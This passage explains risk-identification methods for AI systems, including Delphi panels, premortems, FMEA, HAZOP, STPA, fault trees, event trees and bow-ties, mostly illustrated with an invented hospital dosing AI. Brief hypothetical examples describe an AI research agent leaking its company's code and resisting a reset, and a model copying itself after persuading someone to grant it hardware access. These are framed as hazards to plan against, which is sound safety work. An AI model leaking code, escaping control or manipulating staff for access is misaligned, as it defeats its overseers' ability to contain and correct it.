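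Both protocols usually count every expert equally. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on a test. The facilitator mixes in questions from the same field whose true answers the facilitator knows but the experts don't, and asks for a low, central and high value for each. These three values mark out four ranges, and for a well-calibrated expert the true answers should fall into them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The mismatch is

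D = 2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

where N is the number of test questions, pᵢ is the share of true answers that should fall in range i, and sᵢ is the share that did. The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a mismatch at least this large by bad luck (from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom).

Suppose two experts, Ana and Ben, each answer 20 test questions. The truth falls below Ana's low value three times and above her high value twice, and the other 15 true values split seven and eight around her central value. Her calibration score is about 0.27. Ben is overconfident, so the truth falls below his range five times and above it five times, with the other ten true values split evenly around his central value. His calibration score is about 0.0001. Cooke's method multiplies the calibration score by a second score that rewards narrow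 ranges. If Ana's and Ben's ranges are equally narrow, her answers count roughly 2,000 times as much as his, and in many versions of the method he would get no weight.

| | Delphi | IDEA | Cooke's weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact between experts | Anonymous written rounds | Open discussion between two private answers | None required |
| How the answers combine | Usually a median | Usually a simple average | An average weighted by test scores |
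| Best suited to | Large or scattered panels, or ones with a strong hierarchy | Small mixed teams whose members need to learn from one another | Estimates on which a costly decision depends |
| Main weakness | Little chance to explain reasons | A confident speaker can still sway people | Good test questions are hard to write |

IDEA is probably the best fit for most organisations that use AI. The hospital's problem emerged only when a pharmacist and an AI specialist could question each other. Goodwin and Wright found that most Delphi panels exchange only numbers, and such a panel could easily miss the problem.

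*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* calls for elicitation with calibration, which favours Cooke's approach, but it also lists better methods for calibrated judgement among the things researchers still need to develop. Calibration is especially difficult for outlier events. A pharmacist who accurately estimates how long past software outages lasted may still misjudge a failure that has never happened. Weighting experts by their test scores can also give too little influence to the only person who knows a particular part of the system. If the night nurse does badly on the test, the team should give less weight to the nurse's numbers but still take the nurse's reasons seriously.

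### Two Delphi studies of AI risk

In March 2026, RAND, an American research institute, published *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026), a Delphi study with 24 US experts in AI technology and policy. Over three rounds in January and February 2025, the experts rated 11 types of legal and policy measures that might make a catastrophe less likely. They judged most of the measures to be of uncertain desirability and feasibility. The two most promising were incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards. The lowest rated were mandatory audits, mandatory standards and government restrictions on who may do what.

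The panel rated policies rather than consequences, so the study is mainly useful to a risk team as an example of how Delphi works. By the end, participants had become more sceptical about the feasibility of most measures. They may have heard good reasons, or they may simply have drifted towards the more pessimistic members of the group. The change in ratings doesn't show which, so a facilitator should collect reasons in every round. The answers were also more than a year old when RAND published them, which is a long time in AI policy.

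*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a much larger Delphi study, which surveyed 272 AI experts from around the world in three rounds in late 2025. The experts rated the probability and severity of 24 risks and the vulnerability of different sectors. According to the study's results page, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, they judged that 18 of the 24 risks each had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if current trends continue.

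Such figures are hard to use in planning, even if they are right. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% or more if the 18 risks were independent, but could be as low as 10% if they all had the same cause and always happened together. The ratings of vulnerable sectors also came from AI experts, and a hospital would do better to ask its own pharmacists and nurses.

### Premortems and devil's advocates

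People are often reluctant to criticise a plan when everyone else seems happy with it. The psychologist Gary Klein set out a remedy, the premortem, in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007). The leader asks the team to imagine that the project has already failed badly, rather than asking what might go wrong, as in an ordinary review. Everyone privately writes down reasons for the failure. Then each person reads out one reason at a time, starting with the project manager, until the group has a full list that the manager can use to improve the plan.

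Collins retells one of Klein's examples in *The premortem*. A military team was building software to help plan air campaigns. During the premortem, a member who had said nothing in earlier discussions pointed out that the software would run too slowly on laptops in the field. The developers already had a shortcut that would fix this but had been reluctant to mention it.

The experimental evidence begins with Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington's *Back to the future* (1989). They asked people to explain events that were either certain or only possible, and set in either the past or the future. Certainty made much more difference than timing. Collins reports that people gave about 30% more reasons when they imagined that the event had definitely happened, but the researchers did not assess whether the reasons were any good.

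Later writers have made this result sound much stronger. Klein's article described it as a 30% improvement in people's ability to identify reasons correctly. *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow*, a study in American health clinics, described it as a 30% improvement in accuracy in identifying future outcomes. Staff at the clinics imagined that a new programme to help patients stop smoking had failed at their site, considered why, and suggested fixes. The exercise was sensible enough, but the original result doesn't justify expecting a 30% gain in accuracy from it.

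Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, tested the full method. They gave 178 university students a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak and compared five conditions, including a premortem, a list of pros and cons, and a list of cons alone. By Collins's account, the premortem reduced confidence in the plan about twice as much as either list did. After the students suggested improvements, confidence also recovered most in the premortem group. Lower confidence is an improvement only if the plan is weak, and the result doesn't show that the students found the plan's real flaws. Klein also had an interest in the result, because he invented the premortem.

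Gallop's *How to Catch a Black Swan* is the study closest to a risk team's work. In the experiment, as Collins describes it, 101 experienced managers and engineers worked in teams of four to six on a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. Each team had 45 minutes to identify risks and improve the plan, using either a premortem or ordinary brainstorming. Senior academics then scored the results without knowing which method each team had used. The premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible. They were also better at finding the rare, serious problems that planners had missed in the real project behind the exercise. The results are encouraging, but the experiment involved only about 20 teams and one scenario.

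Evidence from real projects is positive but less rigorous. EFCOG, a group of contractors that run US Department of Energy sites, reviewed 39 premortems held over almost eight years at the Savannah River nuclear site and judged the method far better at drawing out risks. The group chose to review the practice because people there already thought highly of it.

Premortems can also mislead. Hirt and Markman explain that working out why an outcome happened makes supporting evidence come to mind more easily, so the outcome seems more likely. A team that devotes an afternoon to one vivid failure may then spend too much of its budget on preventing it. Considering other outcomes can help, and *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* notes that any alternative seems to work, not only the opposite one. However, the evidence that this improves doctors' reasoning is limited. An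 easy precaution is to run at least two premortems on different failures before choosing safeguards.

A devil's advocate is assigned to argue against the group's view. In the hospital, they might insist that staff would never notice the empty list, and make the others prove otherwise. The method is quick and gives one person permission to be difficult, but colleagues may discount the objections because they know the person is playing a role. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that groups produced better ideas when someone truly disagreed with them than when someone played devil's advocate. Premortems avoid some of this problem because everyone has to criticise the plan. If the team already includes a real dissenter, it should hear that person out before appointing a devil's advocate.

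### Blind spots, rank and conflicts of interest

Even a well-run session can't produce knowledge that nobody in the room has. *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (2020) borrows a distinction from the writer Arthur C. Clarke, who said that forecasts fail through either a lack of nerve or a lack of imagination. AI developers rarely lack nerve, but they are increasingly responsible for imagining the harm their own products could do, and a group with similar training may all overlook the same thing. More rounds of Delphi won't help, because the experts will only agree more closely on an incomplete list.

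The best remedy is to recruit people with different jobs and at least one outsider. Comparing the work of separate teams can also show what each has missed. The evidence for mixed teams is mostly indirect. *fAIlureNotes* supports testing models against users' expectations, and Li and colleagues show which failures the public tends to miss, but neither tested whether a mixed team produces a better plan.

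People may also know about a flaw and keep quiet because of rank. McDermott (2023), writing for the research organisation MITRE, recalls a class in which Klein handed out the agenda and asked for comments. Nobody spoke, though McDermott had noticed oddities in the order of events. Klein had put them there to show how readily people defer to whoever is in charge.

Private writing and anonymous answers are the usual remedies. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, cite a review of earlier experiments in which groups that brainstormed together produced fewer unique ideas than people working alone. In their own test, 43 students assessed a cybersecurity plan, and group premortems changed their confidence no more or less than individual ones. The group work therefore did no measurable harm, but the sample was small and the students had no boss present.

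Anonymity is also hard to keep in a team of six. If only one member works nights, everyone will know who wrote about the night shift. Klein's rule that the project manager speaks first may help. A manager who admits to a serious weakness makes it safer for others to do the same, though one who offers only a trivial weakness will probably have the opposite effect.

Conflicts of interest are harder to remove because the people who know a system best often work for the company that sells it. They may play down a failure that would delay a release or embarrass their employer, perhaps without meaning to. In the four studies in *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021), 2,345 people predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. Imagining failure made people less confident, but it also made them more likely to blame things outside their control,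 such as bad luck or the weather. They were no more likely to do anything to improve their results.

The participants in Gandhi's studies were individuals thinking about their own predictions and goals, not engineers assessing a product, but the risk for a developer's team is clear. Engineers asked why the prescription software failed may list power cuts, hackers and careless doctors, and leave out their own decision to show an empty list. The facilitator can ask separately for causes that the developer controls and require at least one from each person. The studies did not test this fix, so it is only a sensible guess.

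Outside checks are the stronger protection. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* outlines a system in which developers build the risk models and independent experts audit them. Romanosky and colleagues suggest legal safe harbours to protect researchers who look for and report risks. Neither proposal comes with evidence that it improves estimates of harm, and auditors can't check facts that a company withholds. Without Waymo's ratio of remote operators to cars, for example, nobody outside the company can estimate how long the cars would wait in the next blackout.

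## Finding the failures worth planning for

A premortem depends on what people happen to think of during the session. Teams can search more thoroughly by working in two directions. In a forward search, they start from one part of the system, or one action, and ask how it could go wrong. In a backward search, they start from an outcome the organisation could not survive and ask what could cause it. Forward searches are better at finding faults that nobody was worried about, but they produce long lists of minor ones, so most teams need to search backward too.

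### Three forward searches of one function

The most important function of the imaginary hospital's software is to warn doctors about dangerous orders. It reads the order and the patient's record, looks up the drugs in a database, and displays a list of warnings. Three standard techniques expose different problems with this function.

The first is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). Engineers split the system into parts and write down how each part could fail, what would follow, and what might catch the failure.

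| Part | Possible failure | Effect | What might catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link to the drug database | The link drops | The warning list comes up empty | Nothing, because the screen looks normal |
| Feed from patient records | The feed sends yesterday's record | The software misses an allergy that a nurse added today | A nurse who asks the patient again |
| Dose calculator | It reads pounds as kilograms | An order for about twice the safe dose passes | A pharmacist who finds the dose odd |

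In many versions of FMEA, engineers also score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity (S), how often it occurs (O) and how hard it is to detect (D), then rank failures by the product S × O × D. This works badly for outlier events. Suppose the empty list scores 9 for severity, 1 for occurrence because it has never happened, and 9 for detection. Its product is 81, so it ranks below a common false alarm that scores 4 for severity, 7 for occurrence and 3 for detection, for a product of 84. Changing the empty list's occurrence score from 1 to 2 would double its product to 162, but nobody has evidence for either score.

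A team can leave O blank and sort by severity first. An article on rare chemical plant accidents from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2024) similarly advises engineers to settle a scenario's severity before they discuss its frequency. Otherwise, they may drop the scenario simply because it has never happened.

FMEA considers one broken part at a time, so it can miss problems that arise when every part works. A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is better at finding these. The team states what a step should do, then uses guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" to imagine how the step could deviate from that. Teams that study software often add guide words about timing.

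| Guide word | Departure from the design | What could follow |
|---|---|---|
| No | The list is empty | The doctor assumes the order is safe |
| More | The list has 40 warnings | The doctor dismisses them all, including the serious one |
| Late | The warning appears after the pharmacy sends the drug | The patient takes it before anybody reads the warning |
| Other than | The warnings belong to the previous patient | The doctor changes the wrong treatment |

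An engineer doing FMEA would probably miss the second row, because nothing has broken and all 40 warnings may be correct. A HAZOP could miss it too, because it starts from the software's design, which never included the pharmacy's decision to stop checking orders by hand.

To find that decision, the team needs a technique that covers people and management as well. One is system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, describes in four steps:

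1. Name the losses that the organisation wants to avoid and the conditions that could lead to them.
2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls what. It shows the instructions that go one way and the feedback that comes back.
3. Take each instruction or action in turn and consider four ways it could be unsafe: it doesn't happen, it happens and does harm, it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it lasts for the wrong length of time.
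4. Work out why each unsafe action might occur.

One action in the hospital's diagram is a pharmacist checking an order by hand. The first of the four possibilities has already happened, because the pharmacy stopped these checks last year. The second might be a pharmacist checking the order against the same faulty database and wrongly approving it. In step 4, the team asks why the head of pharmacy ended the manual checks. Perhaps the software had caught everything the pharmacists caught for a year, and no report showed whether the automatic check had actually run. In that case, everyone acted sensibly on the information they had, and the problem was the missing feedback.

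STPA also has gaps. A team working from a diagram of departments and instructions may miss details such as whether a weight is in pounds or kilograms, and it will overlook anyone left off the diagram. A small organisation that lacks the resources for all three techniques could start with the Structured What-If Technique (SWIFT), a guided brainstorm that combines "what if" questions with a short list of guide words.

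### STPA for frontier AI

Frontier AI companies publish safety frameworks for managing severe risks. In 2025, Mylius found that these frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but did not describe any systematic way of finding hazards.

To show what STPA could add, Mylius applied it to an imaginary AI company that uses an AI agent for research without knowing whether it can trust the agent, which might leak the company's private code. Mylius took one of 18 hazards and traced four unsafe actions back to their causes. In one case, the safety team notices an attempted leak but delays the shutdown because managers want the research finished, and the security staff lack the authority to insist. In another, the software sends a reset command but the reset fails, and nothing confirms whether it worked, which is much the same problem as the hospital's empty list.

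Some of these causes were missing from an earlier safety argument for the same set-up, but that argument was only a sketch and did not aim to be complete, so finding causes it missed is weak evidence for STPA. Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes, and recommends a trial on a real system with help from its developers. Koessler and Schuett only "encouraged" AI companies to use STPA, the lowest of their three grades, and ranked simpler techniques above it.

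Finding these failures may take less effort than critics expect. Mylius describes a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service and found several defects. Catching those defects at the design stage would probably have prevented at least four major incidents, though that judgement has the benefit of hindsight.

### Backward search with fault trees

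The simplest backward search is the fishbone method. The team writes a bad outcome at the head of a fish-shaped diagram and keeps asking how it might happen, adding each answer as a bone. Koessler and Schuett recommend it for finding the sources of AI risk.

A fault tree adds logic. At the top is the outcome, and below it are the events that could produce it, joined by "and" or "or". (An event tree runs the other way, from a failure to its possible results.) For the hospital, the top event T might be that hundreds of patients get the wrong medicine before anybody notices. For this to happen, the software must approve bad orders and the daily audit must miss them. Suppose a faulty update (U) or a corrupted database (V) could cause the first problem, while the same faulty update (U) or a staff shortage (W) could cause the second. Then

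T = (U or V) and (U or W) = U or (V and W)

The simplified version shows that a faulty update (U) could cause the disaster alone, even though the disaster had seemed to need two separate things to go wrong. This makes the update a common-cause failure. The smallest combinations of events that are enough to produce the outcome, here U alone or V and W together, are called minimal cut sets. A team can find them without knowing the probability of any event.

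NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) describes how the agency gave up on this kind of analysis. Early in the Apollo programme, NASA calculated the chance of taking astronauts to the moon and back safely, and the answer was unacceptably low. Discouraged, it turned away from numerical risk analysis and relied on FMEA and other qualitative methods until the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. It recognised the importance of fault trees only after that. NASA had good reason to doubt its number, but it could have kept the fault trees and left out the probabilities.

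Koessler and Schuett think fault trees may be too simple by themselves for frontier models, because an AI catastrophe could involve companies, governments and markets reacting to one another. Competitive pressure, for example, is hard to represent as a branch of a fault tree.

### Reverse stress tests

Banks search backward from the failure of the whole business. In an ordinary stress test, a bank starts with a scenario, such as a deep recession, and calculates its losses. In a reverse stress test, which British regulators began to require after the 2008 financial crisis, it starts with its own collapse:

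1. Define the point of failure. This may come before the money runs out, for example when other banks refuse to deal with it.
2. Work out how large a loss or disruption would take the bank to that point.
3. Look for events, alone or together, that could do that much damage.
4. Decide which of them are plausible, and change the business if the danger is unacceptable.

Suppose a bank could lose $500 million before others stopped dealing with it. Its AI trading software holds $4 billion in shares and $2 billion in bonds. If s and b are the fractions by which shares and bonds fall, the bank fails when

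4s + 2b ≥ 0.5

with the amounts in billions of dollars. A 12.5% fall in shares would be enough, and so would a 10% fall in shares with a 5% fall in bonds. The bank would then ask what the software itself could do to make things worse. If a fault let it buy twice as many shares, a fall of only 6.25% would finish the bank. That gives the risk team a specific failure to plan for, and nobody has had to predict the market.

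Step 4 is the weak point. Managers who don't want to change anything can choose a cause so extreme, such as a nuclear war, that no bank could be expected to prepare for it. A facilitator should ask for the mildest set of events that would still make the bank fail.

### Consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering

Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, developed consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering (CCE) to protect power grids and other critical infrastructure from sabotage. Its starting assumption is that a skilled and determined attacker will eventually get in. The method has four phases, illustrated here with a grid operator whose AI software schedules power plants:

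1. **Consequence prioritisation.** Managers list the events that would stop the organisation from doing its essential job and rank them by harm. A two-day regional blackout might come first.
2. **System-of-systems analysis.** The team maps everything that such an event would involve, including equipment, software, suppliers and staff. This often uncovers connections that nobody had written down.
3. **Consequence-based targeting.** The team takes the attacker's side and works out what somebody would have to know, reach and change to cause the event.
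4. **Mitigations and protections.** Engineers break the path, ideally with a physical limit that works however the attacker got in.

A risk team can borrow this method for accidents by replacing the attacker with a fault. It would ask what could stop a blackout if the scheduling software gave the worst possible instruction at the worst possible time. The team doesn't need to know why the software might do that, which is a considerable advantage with AI. But mapping a whole system takes a lot of work, so an organisation can do this for only a few outcomes, and it will miss any that the managers left off the first list.

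### What people miss in an incomplete tree

People can overlook what a neat diagram leaves out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested this with a diagram of reasons why a car might not start. They asked college students to imagine 100 trips delayed by a starting failure and estimate how many of the delays were due to each branch of the diagram. Some students saw the full tree, with six main branches and a seventh for "all other problems". Others saw a tree with three of the main branches removed. They told the students that the named branches probably did not cover everything.

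Anyone who allowed for the missing branches should have added those branches' share to "all other problems". *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports the results, including those from a repeat of the test with car mechanics who averaged about 15 years' experience.

| Group | Missing branches | Share given to "all other problems" | Share it should have had |
|---|---|---|---|
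| 93 students | None | 7.8% | – |
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 13 mechanics | None | 6.0% | – |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The branches missing from the first pruned tree accounted for 39 percentage points, but the students added only about 6 to the last category. They spread the rest across the branches they could see. In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also thought that starting failures were less likely overall. Splitting one branch into two made that problem seem more important.

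Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the gaps as the students, which seems a little harsh. The mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to the last category, while students who saw a tree with the same gaps moved 16%. But the groups were so small that the difference may not mean much, and the experienced mechanics still overlooked more than half of what was missing.

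Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, reproduced the effect and tested three explanations for it. By studying how people thought of causes and sorted them into categories, they found that the effect arose mainly because people found it harder to think of causes that weren't in front of them. Ambiguity made it worse when a cause could fit under more than one heading. A corroded cable, for instance, might count as a battery problem or a starting problem. They also varied how credible the cover story was, to test whether people simply trusted the researchers to supply a sensible tree, but credibility explained none of the effect.

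Participants in these experiments estimated likelihoods and weren't asked to look for missing branches, so a team that sets out to find gaps would probably do better. But a director who reads a finished list of AI risks is in much the same position as the students, and the list will still lack those branches if the probabilities are left out. A sensible precaution is to have people write their own lists before they see the team's tree.

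Slovic and colleagues also list routes to disaster that experts have often overlooked. They work well as prompts for checking a tree.

| Often overlooked | Past example | Question for the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Human error | Operators at Three Mile Island repeatedly misread the reactor's problems | What would a tired doctor do with a confusing list? |
| The system as a whole | Loss of pressure in the DC-10 airliner's cargo hold destroyed vital controls | What else uses the drug database? |
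| Slow, cumulative harm | Scientists were slow to discover the damage from acid rain | Could small dosing errors add up over months? |
| Reactions to safety measures | Dams encouraged people to build on flood plains, and average yearly losses rose | Which checks did staff drop once they had the software? |
| Common-cause failure | One fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant | Could one update disable the software and its backup? |

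### Real incidents, made slightly worse

Incident records add cases that planners would not have thought of. They also understate the danger, because an incident that ended harmlessly may have done so by luck. Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy (2020), in *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory*, propose studying "downward counterfactuals", worse versions of a real incident that could plausibly have happened in the same circumstances. They suggest focusing on the versions that pass an agreed level of harm, such as a death.

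The easiest way to find failures worth planning for is to take a past incident and change one fact at a time. Suppose a hospital's database link once dropped for 20 minutes at 4 a.m. on a Sunday. Three orders went through unchecked and all three were safe, so the incident report was only two lines long. At 10 a.m. on a Monday, when doctors place 90 orders an hour, 30 would have gone through unchecked. If the fault had also lasted six hours, 540 would have. Both changes are easy to imagine, and the second would have made the incident an emergency.

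The same approach works for San Francisco. The first fire crew to find a Waymo in its way was going to a burning substation. The same delay could have had far worse consequences if the crew had been going to an apartment building with people inside. Aliman and colleagues cite a fraud in which a criminal used a cloned voice of a company's chief executive to obtain about $243,000. What if hundreds of finance departments had received such a call on the same morning?

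All these variations start from past events, so they are a poor guide to entirely new kinds of failure. Aliman and colleagues accept that people may find new ways to misuse AI or make mistakes that nobody yet understands.

### Language models as scenario generators

Language models can easily produce long lists of possible failures. Mylius argues that the models will be more useful in a structured analysis than in an open-ended brainstorm. STPA breaks the search into small tasks and records how each result follows from the one before, so that people can check the work. For example, examining 25 control actions under each of the four headings gives 100 combinations. A model could draft an entry for each, leaving the experts more time to make corrections.

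The argument is reasonable, but Mylius reports no test of it. Mylius also cites a 2025 study in which Graydon and Lehman looked at a related use of language models, writing arguments that a system is safe. They concluded that people should treat this use as experimental until research shows that it works. Mylius expected reasoning models to become more reliable soon, and models have improved a great deal since.

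Even a better model won't account for the pharmacy having stopped checking orders by hand unless somebody gives it that information. It may also miss the same things as the AI under review, especially if both come from the same developer. Kelly and colleagues found that even the top models can answer the same question differently from one run to the next. That would be a serious flaw in a safety check, but it does less harm in a search for scenarios, because a second run may find something the first missed. Teams should therefore collect their own ideas first, run the model several times, and have a domain expert reject the scenarios that could not happen in their workplace.

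### When to stop, and how to group what turns up

No search can prove that a list of possible failures is complete. Koessler and Schuett strongly recommend ready-made lists of risks to reduce blind spots, but they also warn, according to Ziosi and colleagues, that such lists can give a false sense of completeness.

Two separate teams can get a rough idea of what is missing with a method that ecologists use to count fish. If the first team finds n₁ failures, the second finds n₂, and m appear on both lists, the estimated total is

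N ≈ n₁n₂/m

Suppose two teams find 20 and 15 failures, with 10 in common. The estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Together they have found 25, so about five are probably still missing. The formula assumes that the teams search independently and that every failure is equally easy to find. In practice, both teams tend to find the obvious failures and miss the obscure ones, so the true total is likely to be higher. The estimate can therefore justify more searching, but it should never be treated as proof that the search is complete.

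A more practical rule is to stop when new causes no longer lead to new consequences. A bad update, a corrupted database and a cyberattack could all leave the hospital unable to trust its warnings, so the team can group them under that consequence. A bow-tie diagram can show this, with the shared failure in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Safeguards that prevent the failure go between the causes and the failure, and those that limit the harm go between the failure and its consequences.

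Causes belong in the same scenario only if the same response would work for all of them. A power cut could also leave the hospital without its warnings, but it might take out the lights and phones too. If staff plan to respond by telephoning each ward, a power cut needs its own scenario.

The team then records its results in a risk register. Ziosi and colleagues advise including the scope of the search, the assumptions and methods behind it, and any later changes. A finding such as "we found no way for this to happen" means little unless the reader knows where the team looked.

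### Open problems and the EU code

Developers of frontier models face a harder search. Ziosi and colleagues say that techniques such as HAZOP and FMEA suit systems with clear boundaries and predictable behaviour. They leave three questions open about events, safeguards and consequences:

- How can developers systematically find events with no precedent, when incident records are unrepresentative and cover only the past?
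- How should developers describe the effectiveness of safeguards that have hardly any record of real use?
- How can developers foresee consequences early on, when much of the harm appears only after other companies build the model into their products?

They also find that many companies concentrate on what a model can do and how it tends to behave, and pay less systematic attention to the tools and access it gets or the way people use it. A hospital team would probably start with the model's tools, access and use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* deliberately offers no solutions. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* adds that published scenarios tend to cover one area, such as cyberattacks, and usually leave out part of the chain from hazard to harm.

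The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, covers some of this work. The code is voluntary, but signing it is one way for a company to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Under the code's safety chapter, which applies to the most capable models, developers who sign must identify the large-scale risks their model could pose, write scenarios for each, and base their risk modelling on those scenarios. They must always consider four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over the AI, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Besides a model's capabilities and tendencies, they must consider its access to tools and the setting in which people use it, which is where Ziosi and colleagues find company frameworks weakest.

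The code leaves developers to judge how many scenarios are enough and how detailed they should be. It also doesn't require a particular technique, such as STPA or a fault tree, so two companies could both follow it and search in very different ways. Mylius recommends that companies name their hazard-analysis method in their safety frameworks, which would at least let outsiders see how thoroughly each company had searched.

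## Tracing a failure to its consequences

Once a team has chosen a failure to plan for, it assumes the failure has happened and works out what would follow. Most of this takes only simple arithmetic, but the team has to choose the numbers carefully.

### Wrong doses for two weeks

In another invented example, a hospital group uses AI to recommend medication doses for 1,300 orders a day, and pharmacists review every one. An update then makes the AI wrong for 2% of orders, or 26 a day. If pharmacists catch 75% of the wrong doses, 6.5 a day still reach patients. Assuming that each goes to a different person, the number of patients who receive a wrong dose is

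H = N × e × (1 − c) × T

where N is the number of orders a day, e is the share with a wrong dose, c is the share of wrong doses that pharmacists catch, and T is the number of days before somebody detects the fault and stops it. If that takes 14 days, H is 1,300 × 0.02 × 0.25 × 14 = 91 patients. If it takes 2 days, H is 13.

The calculation doesn't use the probability of a bad update, so the answer would be 91 whether such updates happened once a year or once a century.

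Detection time affects the result most because it can vary the most. A catch rate of 50% would let through five times as many wrong doses as one of 90%, but a fault that lasted three months would harm about 2,000 times as many people as one that lasted an hour. Small faults can also last longer because they are harder to notice. If the update spoiled only 0.2% of doses and nobody noticed for 140 days, the total would again be 91.

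The catch rate depends on the fault. The hospital may know that its pharmacists catch 75% of doctors' mistakes, but it needs to estimate the share they would catch if this particular fault occurred. Pharmacists can easily spot a dose ten times too high, but a dose 30% too high for a patient with weak kidneys is much harder to notice, and the AI may make more errors of that kind than doctors do.

The same update might also make pharmacists trust the AI more. Suppose it adds a short explanation to each dose, and the explanations are convincing even when the doses are wrong. If pharmacists then check less closely and their catch rate falls to 40%, 15.6 wrong doses a day would reach patients, or 218 in 14 days. The problem would probably take longer to detect too, since pharmacists who find fewer errors have less reason to report a problem. If detection took 21 days, 328 wrong doses would reach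 patients, more than three times the original estimate.

### Event trees

An event tree starts with the failure and branches at each safeguard, depending on whether it works. Here, the safeguards are the pharmacists and an alarm that should detect the fault within 2 days. If the alarm fails, a fortnightly audit finds the fault on day 14.

| Do pharmacists stay alert? | Does the alarm work? | Patients who receive a wrong dose |
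|---|---|---|
| Yes, they catch 75% | Yes | 13 |
| Yes, they catch 75% | No | 91 |
| No, they catch 40% | Yes | 31 |
| No, they catch 40% | No | 218 |

The same method works for frontier models. In an example from *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, a developer releases a model that lacks adequate safeguards and can design convincing phishing schemes. The scenario branches on whether criminals adapt the model for attacks, whether existing defences detect the new type of attack, and whether the attackers reach critical infrastructure. The outcomes range from minor disruption to widespread power cuts.

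Analysts who want probabilities assign one to each branch and multiply them along the path. A team can sometimes estimate the branch probabilities even when nobody knows how often the failure itself will happen. For example, the hospital could feed its alarm fake errors to see how often it goes off.

Each probability has to take account of the earlier branches. Suppose pharmacists lose concentration in one case out of ten, and the alarm fails equally often. If the two failures were independent, both would happen in one case out of 100. But if the alarm works by counting pharmacists' corrections, it will stay silent whenever they stop making them, so both failures could happen in one case out of ten.

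Event trees also grow quickly as safeguards are added. Ten safeguards that can each work or fail produce 1,024 paths, so teams usually merge paths that lead to similar harm.

### Bow-ties and weakened safeguards

A bow-tie diagram puts the failure in the middle, with a fault tree of its causes on the left and an event tree of its consequences on the right. Koessler and Schuett use the example of a model that copies itself during or just after training. One possible cause is that the model persuades somebody to give it access to more hardware, and one possible consequence is that nobody knows whether they have found every copy. Keeping the model's computers off outside networks may prevent the failure, and automated searches for copies may limit the harm afterwards.

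More detailed bow-ties include escalation factors, which are conditions that make a safeguard weaker. The right side of the hospital's diagram might include these:

| Consequence | Safeguard | Escalation factor |
|---|---|---|
| Patients receive wrong doses | Pharmacists review every order | The AI has been right for months, so they review more quickly |
| The fault lasts for weeks | An alarm counts pharmacists' corrections | Pharmacists make fewer corrections |
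| Patients stay on the wrong dose at home | Staff phone everyone affected | The software has overwritten its old recommendations |

Koessler and Schuett warn that bow-ties assume a simple chain of cause and effect and leave out interactions. In this table, the escalation factor in the first row causes the one in the second, but a standard bow-tie has no line between them. A team can partly make up for this by checking whether several entries in the last column could share a cause.

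### Shared suppliers and common-cause failures

Suppose 40 hospital groups of the same size use the same dosing model. After 14 days, 3,640 patients would have received a wrong dose. But when a model is widely used, more people might notice a fault. If one hospital found it after 2 days and the supplier immediately warned the others, the total would be 520. This only helps if hospitals can easily report faults and the supplier acts on the reports.

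Organisations may not know that they depend on the same system. For example, two hospitals could buy dosing software from different companies that both rely on the same underlying model. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, describes how ordinary digital products become critical infrastructure when many organisations depend on a few providers. Coupang, a South Korean online retailer, reportedly failed to remove all of a former engineer's access. The resulting leak exposed 33.7 million accounts, equal to about two-thirds of the country's population.

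Governments now plan for accidents of this kind as well as for attacks. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) cites lessons from that outage as the basis for a new entry, "digital resilience failure". *When digital systems fail*, a report from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), calls a "digital pandemic" a plausible scenario that existing arrangements are not designed to handle.

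Common-cause failures can make a backup much less useful than it appears. Reliability engineers often describe this with a beta factor, β, the share of one part's failures that also disable its backup. If each part fails with probability p, the chance that both fail is roughly

βp + [(1 − β)p]²

Suppose the dosing AI and a separate checking program each get one difficult order in 100 wrong. If their errors were independent, both would fail on one difficult order in 10,000. If only 10% of each program's errors were shared (β = 10%), both would fail on about 11. Two models trained on similar data may well share more errors than that.

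A team can't measure β for a failure that has never happened, but it can still list what the system and its backup have in common, such as a supplier, a data feed, a power source or the person who maintains them both.

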